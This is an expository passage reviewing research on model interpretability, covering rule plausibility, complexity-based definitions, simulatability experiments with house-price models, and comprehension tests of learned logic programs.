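Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three properties that people tend to combine under "interpretable". A model's *comprehensibility* is how accurately people apply it to new cases, which is also how Muggleton and colleagues define it. One model is more *justifiable* than another if it violates fewer constraints from the user's existing knowledge, and more *plausible* if a user is more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is very comprehensible but not justifiable.

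Their example of a difference in plausibility comes from rules that a program learned about the quality of life in cities. People gave high ratings to the rule that cities that have hosted the summer Olympics have a high quality of life. They gave low ratings to a rule that predicted the same for cities with at least one music recording and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules are easy to apply, and neither contradicts what people know. The more convincing rule is also the shorter one, so this example alone doesn't support longer rules.

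Fürnkranz and colleagues ran a series of crowdsourcing experiments. They used learning programs to produce 158 pairs of rules about poisonous mushrooms, deaths in traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings. Each pair contained a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. They chose these subjects so that people could understand the rules but could not reliably tell whether the rules were true. Workers in the United States, Britain and Canada judged on a five-point scale which rule in a pair seemed more plausible, and earned seven cents for each judgement.

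Across all the experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements. They showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they had a weak preference for longer ones.

A longer rule can seem more convincing because it describes its subject more fully. "If it has feathers, it is a bird" and "if it has feathers, a beak and two legs, it is a bird" pick out the same animals, but the second gives a fuller description of a bird. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect their results to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more probable than one alone. For example, someone might think a person is more likely to be a bank clerk who campaigns for women's rights than a bank clerk, although the first group is part of the second.

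This is good evidence against the idea that people always find a shorter explanation more acceptable, but it doesn't show that people understand longer rules better. Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility by the mistakes people make in applying a rule, and the workers did not have to apply one. If the preference comes from a fallacy, it would also be a bad reason to make rules longer, because doing so would make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate or easier to use.

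### Why researchers still count

The best argument for size is that a learning program can use it during training. A program may compare thousands of candidate models before selecting one, too many to ask people about each. Piltaver and colleagues think most existing measures are too crude, but they still want measures that a computer can calculate, partly because learning programs need something to guide their search. Counting is also quick and repeatable. Two laboratories will count the same number of leaves in the same tree, though two groups of students asked about that tree may well give different answers.

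An ordinary tree-learning program picks the question that looks best at each step and doesn't go back to change earlier choices. GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), one of the methods in Billa and colleagues' benchmark, instead searches for a tree that is provably the best possible when each input has only two possible values. It produces smaller trees with competitive accuracy. However, Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly aim for sparsity took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

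Even critics of size as a measure find it useful. Kliegr, who with two co-authors questioned the preference for short rules, presented a method in a 2017 doctoral thesis that adjusts the numerical boundaries in learned rules and removes the parts that become unnecessary. On 22 datasets, it cut the total number of conditions by 53% on average with no loss of accuracy. If two sets of rules have the same format and work equally well, most people who have to apply them would surely prefer the one with fewer conditions.

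The case for judging models by size is much weaker when they also differ in other ways. We can't tell from the number of conditions whether a table is better than a tree, or whether an invented predicate such as `grandparent_1` makes a program easier to read. There is also no obvious number of conditions at which a model stops being comprehensible.

### Ranking models by the cost of answering questions

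Someone who wants to understand a decision may have a specific question and not want to read the whole model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a machine learning system accept or reject papers. An author whose paper is rejected might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted. The author might also ask which features were enough to cause the rejection, whatever the paper's other features, or how many of the possible papers that share certain features the system would accept.

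Barceló and colleagues propose that one class of models is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if a computer can answer the question with less work. They treat a model as a function that takes *n* yes-or-no features and returns yes or no. For a question Q and two classes of models C₁ and C₂, C₁ is strictly more interpretable if

- answering Q for models in C₁ belongs to a complexity class K₁ (a group of problems that need a similar amount of computation),
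- answering Q for models in C₂ is at least as hard as every problem in a class K₂, and
- K₂ contains K₁ and also contains harder problems.

The smallest-change question shows why the type of model matters. Suppose a linear model accepts papers that score at least 0, and one paper scores −4. Changing one feature would add 3 to its score, changing another would add 2, and changing any other would add at most 1. The computer starts with the largest increase, which raises the score to −1. The second largest raises it to 1, so the paper needs two changes to be accepted.

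For a decision tree, the computer can go to each "accept" leaf and count how many answers on the path to it differ from the rejected paper's. The smallest count is the fewest answers that would have to change for the paper to be accepted.

Neither method works for a neural network with hidden layers, because two changes that have no effect separately may have a large effect together. In the worst case, every known method requires a search that grows very quickly with the number of features. With 50 features, there are 2,118,760 ways to choose which five to change.

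The table gives Barceló and colleagues' results. "Polynomial" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is usually treated as manageable. Computer scientists believe that all the other entries are harder, that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are harder still. The first column is for free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin.

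| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most *k* changes reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are there *k* or fewer features that guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of features guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many possible inputs with these features get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

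Questions about neural networks are never easier for a computer to answer than the same questions about decision diagrams or linear models, and are usually harder. This agrees with the common view that neural networks are less interpretable. Neither decision diagrams nor linear models are easier for every question, though. With a linear model, a computer can easily find the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, because it can keep the ones that contribute most, but counting the accepted inputs is as hard as it is for a neural network. With a decision diagram, counting the accepted inputs is easy and finding the smallest set of features is hard. So even under a precise definition, which type of model is more interpretable depends on what someone wants to know.

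Barceló and colleagues also used a finer measure of difficulty to prove that some questions are harder to answer about deep neural networks than about shallow ones. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that combine the predictions of many smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to models that add up a separate function of each feature.

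Barceló and colleagues are right not to claim that theirs is *the* right definition of interpretability. Their results concern whole classes of models in the worst case, so a neural network with three inputs may be much easier to analyse than a tree with a thousand leaves. The results also measure a computer's work, and a computer could quickly find the smallest change that would reverse the verdict of a tree like Quinlan's even though the chess master couldn't read the tree. The definition seems most useful for people who will ask a computer about the model instead of reading it themselves, such as a rejected author, who may not care how the model works if the answer is correct.

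### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious attempt to define interpretability formally in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They begin with the reader, whom they assume to have a fixed vocabulary of concepts and a limited capacity for reasoning. For a reader like this, they require three things of a model:

- **Its concepts must match the reader's.** If the reader thinks that enlarging a picture of an apple makes the apple score higher on *size*, the model's score for *size* must rise too. The amount does not matter, because people can choose any units they like.
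- **Its output must depend only on those concepts.** Turning the apple upside down doesn't change how round or how large it is. If these are the model's only concepts, it must still give the same answer.
- **It must combine the concepts in a way the reader can follow.** Nobody can make sense of a rule with a thousand conditions, even if each condition is clear.

Barbiero and colleagues express each requirement as a symmetry, meaning that some property stays the same under a certain kind of change. For example, the absolute value of a number stays the same when the number's sign changes. They chose symmetries because physicists and mathematicians have built successful theories on them.

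The third requirement is the easiest to work through. Suppose that the reader can follow only straight-line relationships, in which an equal increase in a concept always has an equal effect. Let *f*(*c*) be the model's output when a concept has the value *c*. To test for a straight line, we take two points at the same distance δ on either side of *c* and average their outputs. The result should equal the output in the middle:

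½ [*f*(*c* + δ) + *f*(*c* − δ)] = *f*(*c*)

For *f*(*c*) = 2*c* + 1, with *c* = 3 and δ = 1, the outputs at *c* + δ and *c* − δ are 9 and 5. Their average is 7, which equals *f*(3), so the function passes, as it would for any other *c* and δ. For *f*(*c*) = *c*², the outputs at the same inputs are 16 and 4, which average 10, but *f*(3) is 9. In general the average is *c*² + δ², so this function fails for every δ except zero.

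Calculus makes it unnecessary to check every possible δ separately, which would be impossible. For a smooth function and a very small δ, the gap between the average and the middle is about ½δ² times the second derivative, *f*″(*c*). The requirement therefore becomes *f*″(*c*) = 0 everywhere, and only functions of the form *f*(*c*) = θ₁*c* + θ₀ satisfy it, where θ₁ and θ₀ are constants. A designer can penalize nonzero *f*″ during training, which makes the model more likely to meet the requirement but doesn't guarantee it. Or the designer can build the model so that it can only represent straight lines, and then it meets the requirement even on inputs unlike any in the training data.

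A designer can also impose sparsity as a symmetry, by requiring the model's output to stay the same whenever the concepts it should ignore change. Barbiero and colleagues treat sparsity as an option for particular readers, not a requirement for every interpretable model. They cite Rudin, who also says that sparsity is useful only in some domains.

#### When a user study is necessary

According to Barbiero and colleagues, once we have chosen the requirements, we can calculate whether a model meets them. For example, we don't need to survey readers to know that *c*² is not a straight line. But we do need to study people to find out which requirements suit them and how best to present the model to them.

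This division is sensible, but the first requirement depends on people more than it might suggest. In one experiment, Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image with more and more red in it and tested whether three models that process both images and text ranked them correctly. The models' rankings mostly differed, and two models could also give a different answer when the same two images swapped places. The researchers needed no participants because they had added the red themselves and knew the right order. But for a concept such as *round*, or *lesion* in a medical image, someone has to supply human judgements to compare with the model's scores.

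A more serious problem with the third requirement is that its test for straight lines does not limit how many concepts a model may use. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models that use 623 concepts to choose the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 2,000. They count these models as meeting the requirement because the step from concepts to tokens is linear. But this step can involve 623 × 2,000 = 1,246,000 weights, and the requirement was meant to respect the limits of human reasoning. They also trained a larger model whose predictions depend mainly on about 500 concepts, and they say that this many are difficult for a person to inspect. A designer could limit the number of concepts, but could not calculate the right limit from the model alone.

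Barbiero and colleagues also argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. They add a second component, the "residual", which learns whatever the concepts leave out, and train it so that it cannot affect the readable part. Of the interpretable language models they tested, the one with this design predicted text best. But when they switched the residual off, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to roughly that of a model that uses concepts alone, more than ten times that of an ordinary language model. So the design keeps a readable component inside an accurate model, but much of the accuracy comes from the component that the reader can't follow.

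Barbiero and colleagues accept that some claims about interpretability are about people, and that researchers need user studies to refute them. Their example is the claim that a person can correctly predict what a model will do with an unfamiliar input.

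## Predicting a model's output: the house-price experiment

People who understand a model should be able to work out what it will predict. Researchers call this simulatability. They can test it by giving people an input, asking what the model will output, and comparing their answers with the model's actual output.

Lipton describes a strict version, in which a person takes the input and the model's parameters and goes through every calculation in a "reasonable" time. He accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human abilities are limited enough to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a day is about three orders of magnitude longer than a minute.

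A decision tree's comprehensibility also depends on whether the person has to understand the whole tree or only use it to make one prediction. Someone who could work out the attributes in Quinlan's chess tree could follow a single path to an answer without understanding the whole tree.

Lipton distinguishes simulatability from three other things that people may mean when they call a model interpretable:

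- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A node in a medical decision tree might stand for "diastolic blood pressure over 150", for example.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning program. For a linear model they can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.
- **Post-hoc explanation:** people get useful information about the model without necessarily learning how it works.

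The intuitive meaning of a weight in a linear model can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the first three properties as levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person can apply the rule "answer yes if *x*₇ is greater than 3" without knowing what *x*₇ measures or how a program arrived at the rule.

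Billa and colleagues used Lipton's terms to label the methods in their benchmark, classing decision trees as simulatable, linear models as decomposable and k-nearest neighbours as algorithmically transparent. But they labelled methods rather than individual models, so a tree with thousands of nodes has the same label as one with three.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides tests of interpretability into three levels by whether they involve people and how realistic the task is.

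In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task. Doctors might use a system to make diagnoses, or students might use a program that gives homework hints and then take a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the machine's explanations with human-written ones. These tests give the strongest evidence, but they take a lot of time and may require highly trained participants.

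In *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task, so researchers can usually recruit members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In *forward simulation*, they receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output".

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a proxy measure instead of human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy or the type of model. Counts of leaves and conditions are proxies of this kind, and experiments like Piltaver and colleagues' provide the validation they require.

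### One model presented in four ways

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four human-grounded experiments with 3,800 people in total. The experiments tested whether people could predict the model's output (forward simulation) and whether they used the model well. The second is closer to what most users want from a model.

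Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, its maintenance fee and its distance from the subway. For some participants the model used all eight, and for others it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Within each of these groups, some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The two-input formula was

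price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The two models were about equally accurate, each explaining 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used only apartments for which the two rounded predictions matched. The groups therefore saw the same predictions in different forms, so the comparison is much cleaner than one between, say, a decision tree and a neural network.

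The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and another 250 who had no model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves.

Ten of the new apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the researchers chose them because the model would overprice them.

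### Predicting the model and predicting the price

One of the unusual apartments had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-input model's prediction, before rounding, was

$350,000 × 2 + $1,000 × 750 − $260,000 = $1,190,000.

The apartment had actually sold for $649,000. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if there is only one bedroom.

Suppose Ana has seen the formula. She works out the prediction correctly and accepts it as her estimate of the price. Ben has not seen the formula, and guesses that the model will predict $900,000. When he sees the actual prediction, he thinks it is far too high and estimates the price at $750,000.

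| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Guess of the model's prediction | $1,190,000 | $900,000 |
| Simulation error (distance from the model's prediction) | $0 | $290,000 |
| Estimate of the selling price | $1,190,000 | $750,000 |
| Deviation (distance of this estimate from the model's prediction) | $0 | $440,000 |
| Prediction error (distance from the real price) | $541,000 | $101,000 |

Ana predicts the model's output perfectly but predicts the price much less accurately than Ben does. She needs only the formula and some arithmetic to predict the output, even if the formula is wrong, but to predict the price she would have to know something about what buyers pay for.

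The two abilities are still related. If people use their guess of the model's prediction as their estimate of the price, then

prediction error ≤ simulation error + the model's own error.

People who learn to predict an accurate model will also become good at the task, but if the model is wrong by $541,000, people who predict it perfectly and trust it will be wrong by the same amount.

Simulatability and comprehensibility, as Fürnkranz and colleagues define the latter, require only that people can predict the model's output. Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires people to get better at the task itself, so for apartment prices the experiment would measure how far their estimates are from the real price. A partly wrong model could still meet this criterion if people learned more from it than from the data alone. Michie's weak and strong criteria don't require people to predict anything.

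If a learned program is always correct, predicting its output is the same as predicting the truth. ILP problems are often clean enough for a program to get every case right, so researchers can test both abilities with one set of questions. Apartment prices are too noisy for a model to predict perfectly, so researchers have to test the two abilities separately.

People can also predict an accurate model's output without understanding the model. Someone who knows the property market well will usually make an estimate close to the model's, because both estimates are close to the real price. A simulation test therefore needs a comparison group, as a teaching test does. In the house-price experiment, the comparison group was the people who could not see the formula.

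### Better simulation without better decisions

As expected, people who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output best. Those who saw the eight-input formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula, presumably because few of them wanted to add up eight products in their heads. Showing people a model therefore does not always make it easier to simulate.

The researchers also expected people to follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input one on ordinary apartments, but they found no significant difference. People who saw the two-input formula did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Having any model made people's estimates more accurate than having none, but on average they would have done better still to accept the model's predictions without adjusting them.

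The most surprising result was that people who could see a formula stayed closer than others to the models' price for one of the unusual apartments. This was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which both models priced at about $1.5 million. It had no real selling price, but it is hard to believe that buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for a second and third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

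The evidence from the real apartment that sold for $649,000 is less clear. People who saw a formula gave significantly worse estimates of the apartment's price, but the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction. These results are hard to reconcile because, for estimates between the real price and the model's prediction, being further from one means being closer to the other. People who had no model gave the most accurate estimates.

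The second experiment tested whether New York's high prices had confused people. The researchers divided the prices by ten, recruited 750 new participants, and obtained very similar results, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

### Why the three outcomes came apart

People can use the formula to work out what the model will predict, but it gives them little information about how much to trust the model. All participants could judge the model's accuracy from the ten practice apartments, whether or not they saw the formula. So it is not very surprising that seeing the formula made no detectable difference to how closely they followed the model's predictions.

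Someone who looks for the model's mistake can find it in the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their unusual apartments by looking at the large weight on bathrooms and asking where it would lead to bad predictions. They had time, expertise and a reason to look for errors. The participants had less reason to look, since they had a series of prices to estimate and received a flat payment of $2.50.

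In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and changes the estimate to $900,000, the weight given to the prediction is 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one, or between hidden-model predictions labeled "Model" and those labeled "Human Expert".

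However, people who saw a formula were now no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers suggested two reasons. One is that people who had already priced an apartment themselves were more likely to have noticed its odd layout, whereas in the earlier experiments the numbers in the formula may have distracted them from it. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. For the unusual apartments, those who could not see the formula tended to guess a lower prediction than the model made, apparently because they assumed that it would allow for the layout. Anchoring on this low guess may have made their own price estimates more accurate.

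The fourth experiment, with 800 people, no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction. Again, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's excessive prices, so anchoring on their own guess cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to deviate more from the model, and among those who saw it, there was no longer a significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who did not.

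Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula overloads people with information and so makes them miss unusual cases. This is plausible but not certain, because the warning also included an instruction to take the unusual layout into account when estimating the price. A person might notice the three bathrooms, see that the formula adds $350,000 for each, and trust the model's estimate over their own. The warning could have helped by encouraging such people to disagree with the model.

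In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-input formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions than other people did, probably because they remembered the values it gave to a bathroom and a square foot and had begun to use them. The researchers treated this as a problem for their measurements and changed the design. But it is close to what Michie wanted from machine learning, which was for people to learn rules from the machine and apply them themselves. To meet his ultra-strong criterion, their estimates would also have to be closer to the real prices than those of people who had studied only the data.

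The experiments tested members of the public on one linear model, and experts using a tree or a list of rules might behave differently. People with the two-input model could also see six facts that it ignored, which may have made it look too simple. Visible models can still be useful to field workers who have to apply a rule without a computer. They need to be able to simulate the rule, and the short visible formula was best for that.

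### Later experiments with prices and demand

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, also asked people to estimate house prices, but found the opposite pattern. Their 236 participants received either no explanation or one of three kinds. The most successful kind gave ranges of values for a house's features that would have led to a different prediction. When people could see the AI's prediction, those with this explanation estimated the true price more accurately than those with none. But when the prediction was hidden and people had to guess it, no kind of explanation made a significant difference.

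Röber and colleagues interpret the better price estimates as a sign that people understood the model better, but people may have improved simply by staying closer to the AI's estimate. The AI was generally more accurate than they were, and in a later part of the experiment, people with these explanations were also more willing to let it set the price.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a result more favourable to transparent models. People predicted bike demand with a mean error of 108.75 when the model was transparent and 115.90 when it was a black box, a difference of about 6%. The transparent model came with plots of how each input affected demand, which may be easier to understand than a column of weights. As in the apartment experiments, people generally struggled to do better than the model.

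Simulation tests may also make explanations look more useful than they are in practice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) argues that asking people to predict an AI's output forces them to pay attention to the AI, while people making a decision concentrate on the decision. People might therefore learn more from an explanation in a forward simulation test than they would in ordinary use.

### Predicting an AI from its explanations

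Two simulation studies from 2026 tested explanations of individual decisions. (Some researchers now replace the human predictors with language models, which, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), can bypass the explanation.)

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a related question, either alone or with its explanation of that answer. Hong and Roth told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With so few people, a gain of two percentage points could easily be chance, and it does little to justify the much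 larger increase in confidence.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did more to prevent people from using what they already knew. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The AI put a line in class A if one particular stretch contained a peak, and in class B if it contained a valley. The stretch was in a different place on each line, and the rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured overlay marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used, but people had to work out for themselves what to look for there. They practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

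The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area covered the right stretch:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between 100% and 85% accurate highlighting was inconclusive, but people's predictions were clearly less accurate at 70% and 55%, where nobody scored above 75%. Even with perfect highlighting, many people scored close to chance while others did very well, so few were near the average of 69%. A faithful explanation is evidently not enough for everyone. People's own ratings would not have revealed the problem, because 37% of those with the least accurate highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

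The simulated AI was always right, so people who predicted it correctly also classified the line correctly. Baer and colleagues point out that real models can learn a false pattern, and that an accurate explanation of such a model would be wrong about the task. They propose that future experiments vary an explanation's accuracy about the model separately from its accuracy about the task.

They also asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 people with perfect highlighting who predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, only 12 described the right pattern. Nine described a different one, and two reported none. Some of them may have learned to use the overlay without understanding the AI's rule. Others may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, like the specialists whose skills Michie had tried to turn into programs.

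## Family relations: a comprehension test for learned programs

Teachers test how well children understand a text by asking questions about it. Some answers are not stated in the text, so the children have to infer them. In one English exercise, children read that people long thought chimpanzees were the cleverest animals after humans, but that there is now proof that dolphins may be cleverer. They then have to say which animals people think may be the cleverest. The proportion of correct answers over a whole test measures how well a child has understood.

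*How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, 2016) adapted this kind of test to logic programs. Participants study a program, such as the grandparent rules with the predicates named `p` and `p1`, and then work out whether a statement such as `p(john,harry)` is true. Muggleton and colleagues reported the same experiment again in 2018, along with one about a made-up chemistry.

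### Comprehensibility and four related measures

The researchers write the comprehensibility of a program P to a group of people S, such as the students on a particular course, as C(S,P). This is the average accuracy of people in S on new cases after they have briefly studied the program and can no longer see it. The new cases must be a random sample of those P applies to. If three students answer seven, six and five out of seven questions correctly, C is 18/21, or about 0.86.

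Some of the other measures depend on whether readers already know a predicate. A predicate is *public* for a group if everyone in it knows it, as English speakers know `father`, and otherwise it is *private*. The measures are:

- *Inspection time*, T(S,P): how long people study the program, on average, before they apply it to new cases.
- *Predicate recognition*, R(S,p): how often people give the correct public name to a predicate that they see under a private one.
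- *Naming time*, N(S,p): how long people study the program, on average, before they give the predicate a public name.
- *Textual complexity*, Sz(P): the number of times that predicates, function symbols and variables occur in the program.

The researchers expected people to understand a program better if it was short and they recognised its predicates. They also expected people who understood a program to need less time, and people who took a long time to name a predicate to get the name wrong. They wrote these predictions as proportions, such as C ∝ 1/Sz, where C is comprehensibility and Sz is the program's size. They can't have meant this literally, because a program a quarter as long would then be four times as comprehensible, and C cannot be greater than 1.

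### Counting the symbols

The experiment used programs for four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each relation had one version with an invented predicate, `p1`, for *parent*, and one without it. None of the programs contains function symbols, and every predicate has two variables, so each occurrence of a predicate adds three to the count.

Without the invented predicate, great-grandparent needs a separate rule for every combination of fathers and mothers over three generations. One of the eight is

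```
p(X,Y) :- father(X,U), father(U,Z), mother(Z,Y).
```

This rule has four predicates and eight variables, so the program's complexity is 8 × 12 = 96. With the invented predicate, a single rule does the work of all eight:

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,U), p1(U,Z), p1(Z,Y).
```

The program also needs two short rules to define `p1`, one for fathers and one for mothers, so its complexity is 12 + 6 + 6 = 24. If the two people are *n* generations apart, the version without the invented predicate has 2ⁿ rules and a complexity of 3(*n* + 1) × 2ⁿ, while the version with it has a complexity of 3(*n* + 1) + 12. For great-great-grandparents, the complexities would be 240 and 27.

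| Relation | Complexity without `p1` | Complexity with `p1` |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 |

The invented predicate makes the grandfather program longer. Its two defining rules add 12 symbols, but it replaces only one rule of nine.

The grandfather program with `p1` also seems to contain a mistake. Both papers print its main rule as

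```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

This means that X is a parent of Y's father. In the experiment's family tree, Matilda is the mother of John, who is Harry's father, so the rule makes Matilda Harry's grandfather. It also misses that Jake is Ted's grandfather, because they are related through Ted's mother. The correct rule, `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)`, has the same complexity. If the students saw the rule as printed, the two versions of this program did not describe the same relation, so their scores are not comparable.

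### The experiment

The researchers first tried the material on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London with a strong background in logic and in Prolog, a logic programming language. Thirteen of them answered every question correctly. About a third made notes on their question sheets, and some of these notes showed that the students had given the predicates meaningful names before answering, without being asked.

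The main experiment followed in April 2016 with cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, who had all passed at least one Prolog course. Of the 87 who took part, three did not finish. The researchers excluded another six who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions, which left 78. Excluding those six probably made the programs look slightly more comprehensible than they were for the whole class, since they may well have understood the least.

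The students worked through the four programs at their own pace, always in the order grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent, ancestor. For each one they saw the family tree, the list of facts and the rules for `p`. The researchers varied three things:

- **Names.** Some students saw `father`, `mother` and ordinary first names. Others saw `q1`, `q2` and two-letter codes for the people.
- **The invented predicate.** Each student saw `p1` in two of the four programs, either the first and third or the second and fourth.
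- **When to name the relation.** Some students had to suggest a meaningful name for `p` before they answered the questions, and others afterwards.

The test had seven questions about each program. Of the seven that Muggleton and colleagues give for grandparent, five asked whether `p` held between two people, such as Bill and Bob. The other two asked for whom it held. For `p(john,X)`, students could choose Sam, Jo, both or "false". They could also answer "don't know" to any question. Someone who guessed every answer would get about three right, half of the first five and a quarter of the other two.

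### Scores, names and time

Students who worked out what `p` meant did much better than those who gave it a wrong name. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of seven, with the number of students in brackets.

| Relation | Correct name | Wrong name | No name | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) | 5.9 |
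| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) | 4.2 |

The difference between students who gave a correct name and those who gave a wrong one was significant for all four relations. Most wrong names for grandparent and great-grandparent were too specific, such as "grandfather" or "greatgrandson", while those for ancestor were typically too general, such as "related".

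Students who took longer tended to score lower (r = −0.38), and differences in time account for about 14% of the variation in scores. However, the researchers define inspection time as time spent studying the program, but they measured the time until a student had answered all seven questions. A student who found the questions hard would therefore take longer, even without studying the program for longer.

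Students who named a predicate correctly were generally faster than those who named it incorrectly, except for ancestor, but most of these differences were not significant. Schmid and colleagues suggest that if someone takes a long time to name a predicate, the ILP system could show them pairs for which it is true, perhaps by highlighting them in the family tree.

### Did ordinary names and the invented predicate help?

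Students who saw ordinary names scored higher on all four programs. The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where Schmid and colleagues estimated it at 1.55 points (p = 0.03). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. For great-grandparent, the difference was 1.12 points, with p = 0.069, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The names of the people changed along with the names of the predicates, so this does not show that predicate names help by themselves. A student who reads that Bill is Bob's grandfather knows that Bob is not Bill's grandfather, which answers another of the questions. With only codes, the student has to check the rules or the tree again. The benefit may come from what people already know about families, and a program about an unfamiliar subject would not offer this help even with well-chosen names.

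The invented predicate did not help in general. The researchers expected it to help most with great-grandparent, where it removes three quarters of the symbols. Students who had it scored an estimated 1.59 points higher, but only if they saw meaningless names and did not have to name `p` until after the questions. Even then, the p-value was 0.09. The experiment had eight combinations of conditions, so if the groups were of similar size, this comparison involved only about twenty students.

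Schmid and colleagues explain that these students had the hardest task because they had neither familiar names nor a prompt to think about what `p` meant. A shorter program may well matter most to such readers. But the difference is so uncertain that it could easily be chance, and it hardly supports the statement in the paper's introduction that comprehensibility is positively correlated with how compact new predicates make a description. The later paper and Muggleton's 2024 university lecture, *Comprehensibility*, both list the prediction about invented predicates as "partially confirmed".

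Students always saw the invented predicate as `p1`, never as `parent`, even in programs that otherwise used ordinary names. The experiment therefore tested whether readers benefit from a shorter program with an unexplained symbol, the kind of program an ILP system produces, but not how much an invented predicate would help once someone had given it a meaningful name.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing this. Participants used rules about what fictional aliens liked to eat or which medicines they needed. When a combination of conditions occurred more than once, the researchers either wrote it out each time or defined it once and referred to it by name. Participants took about 8 seconds longer with the named version for meals and 13 seconds longer for medicines, and they were not significantly more accurate.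 The researchers suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

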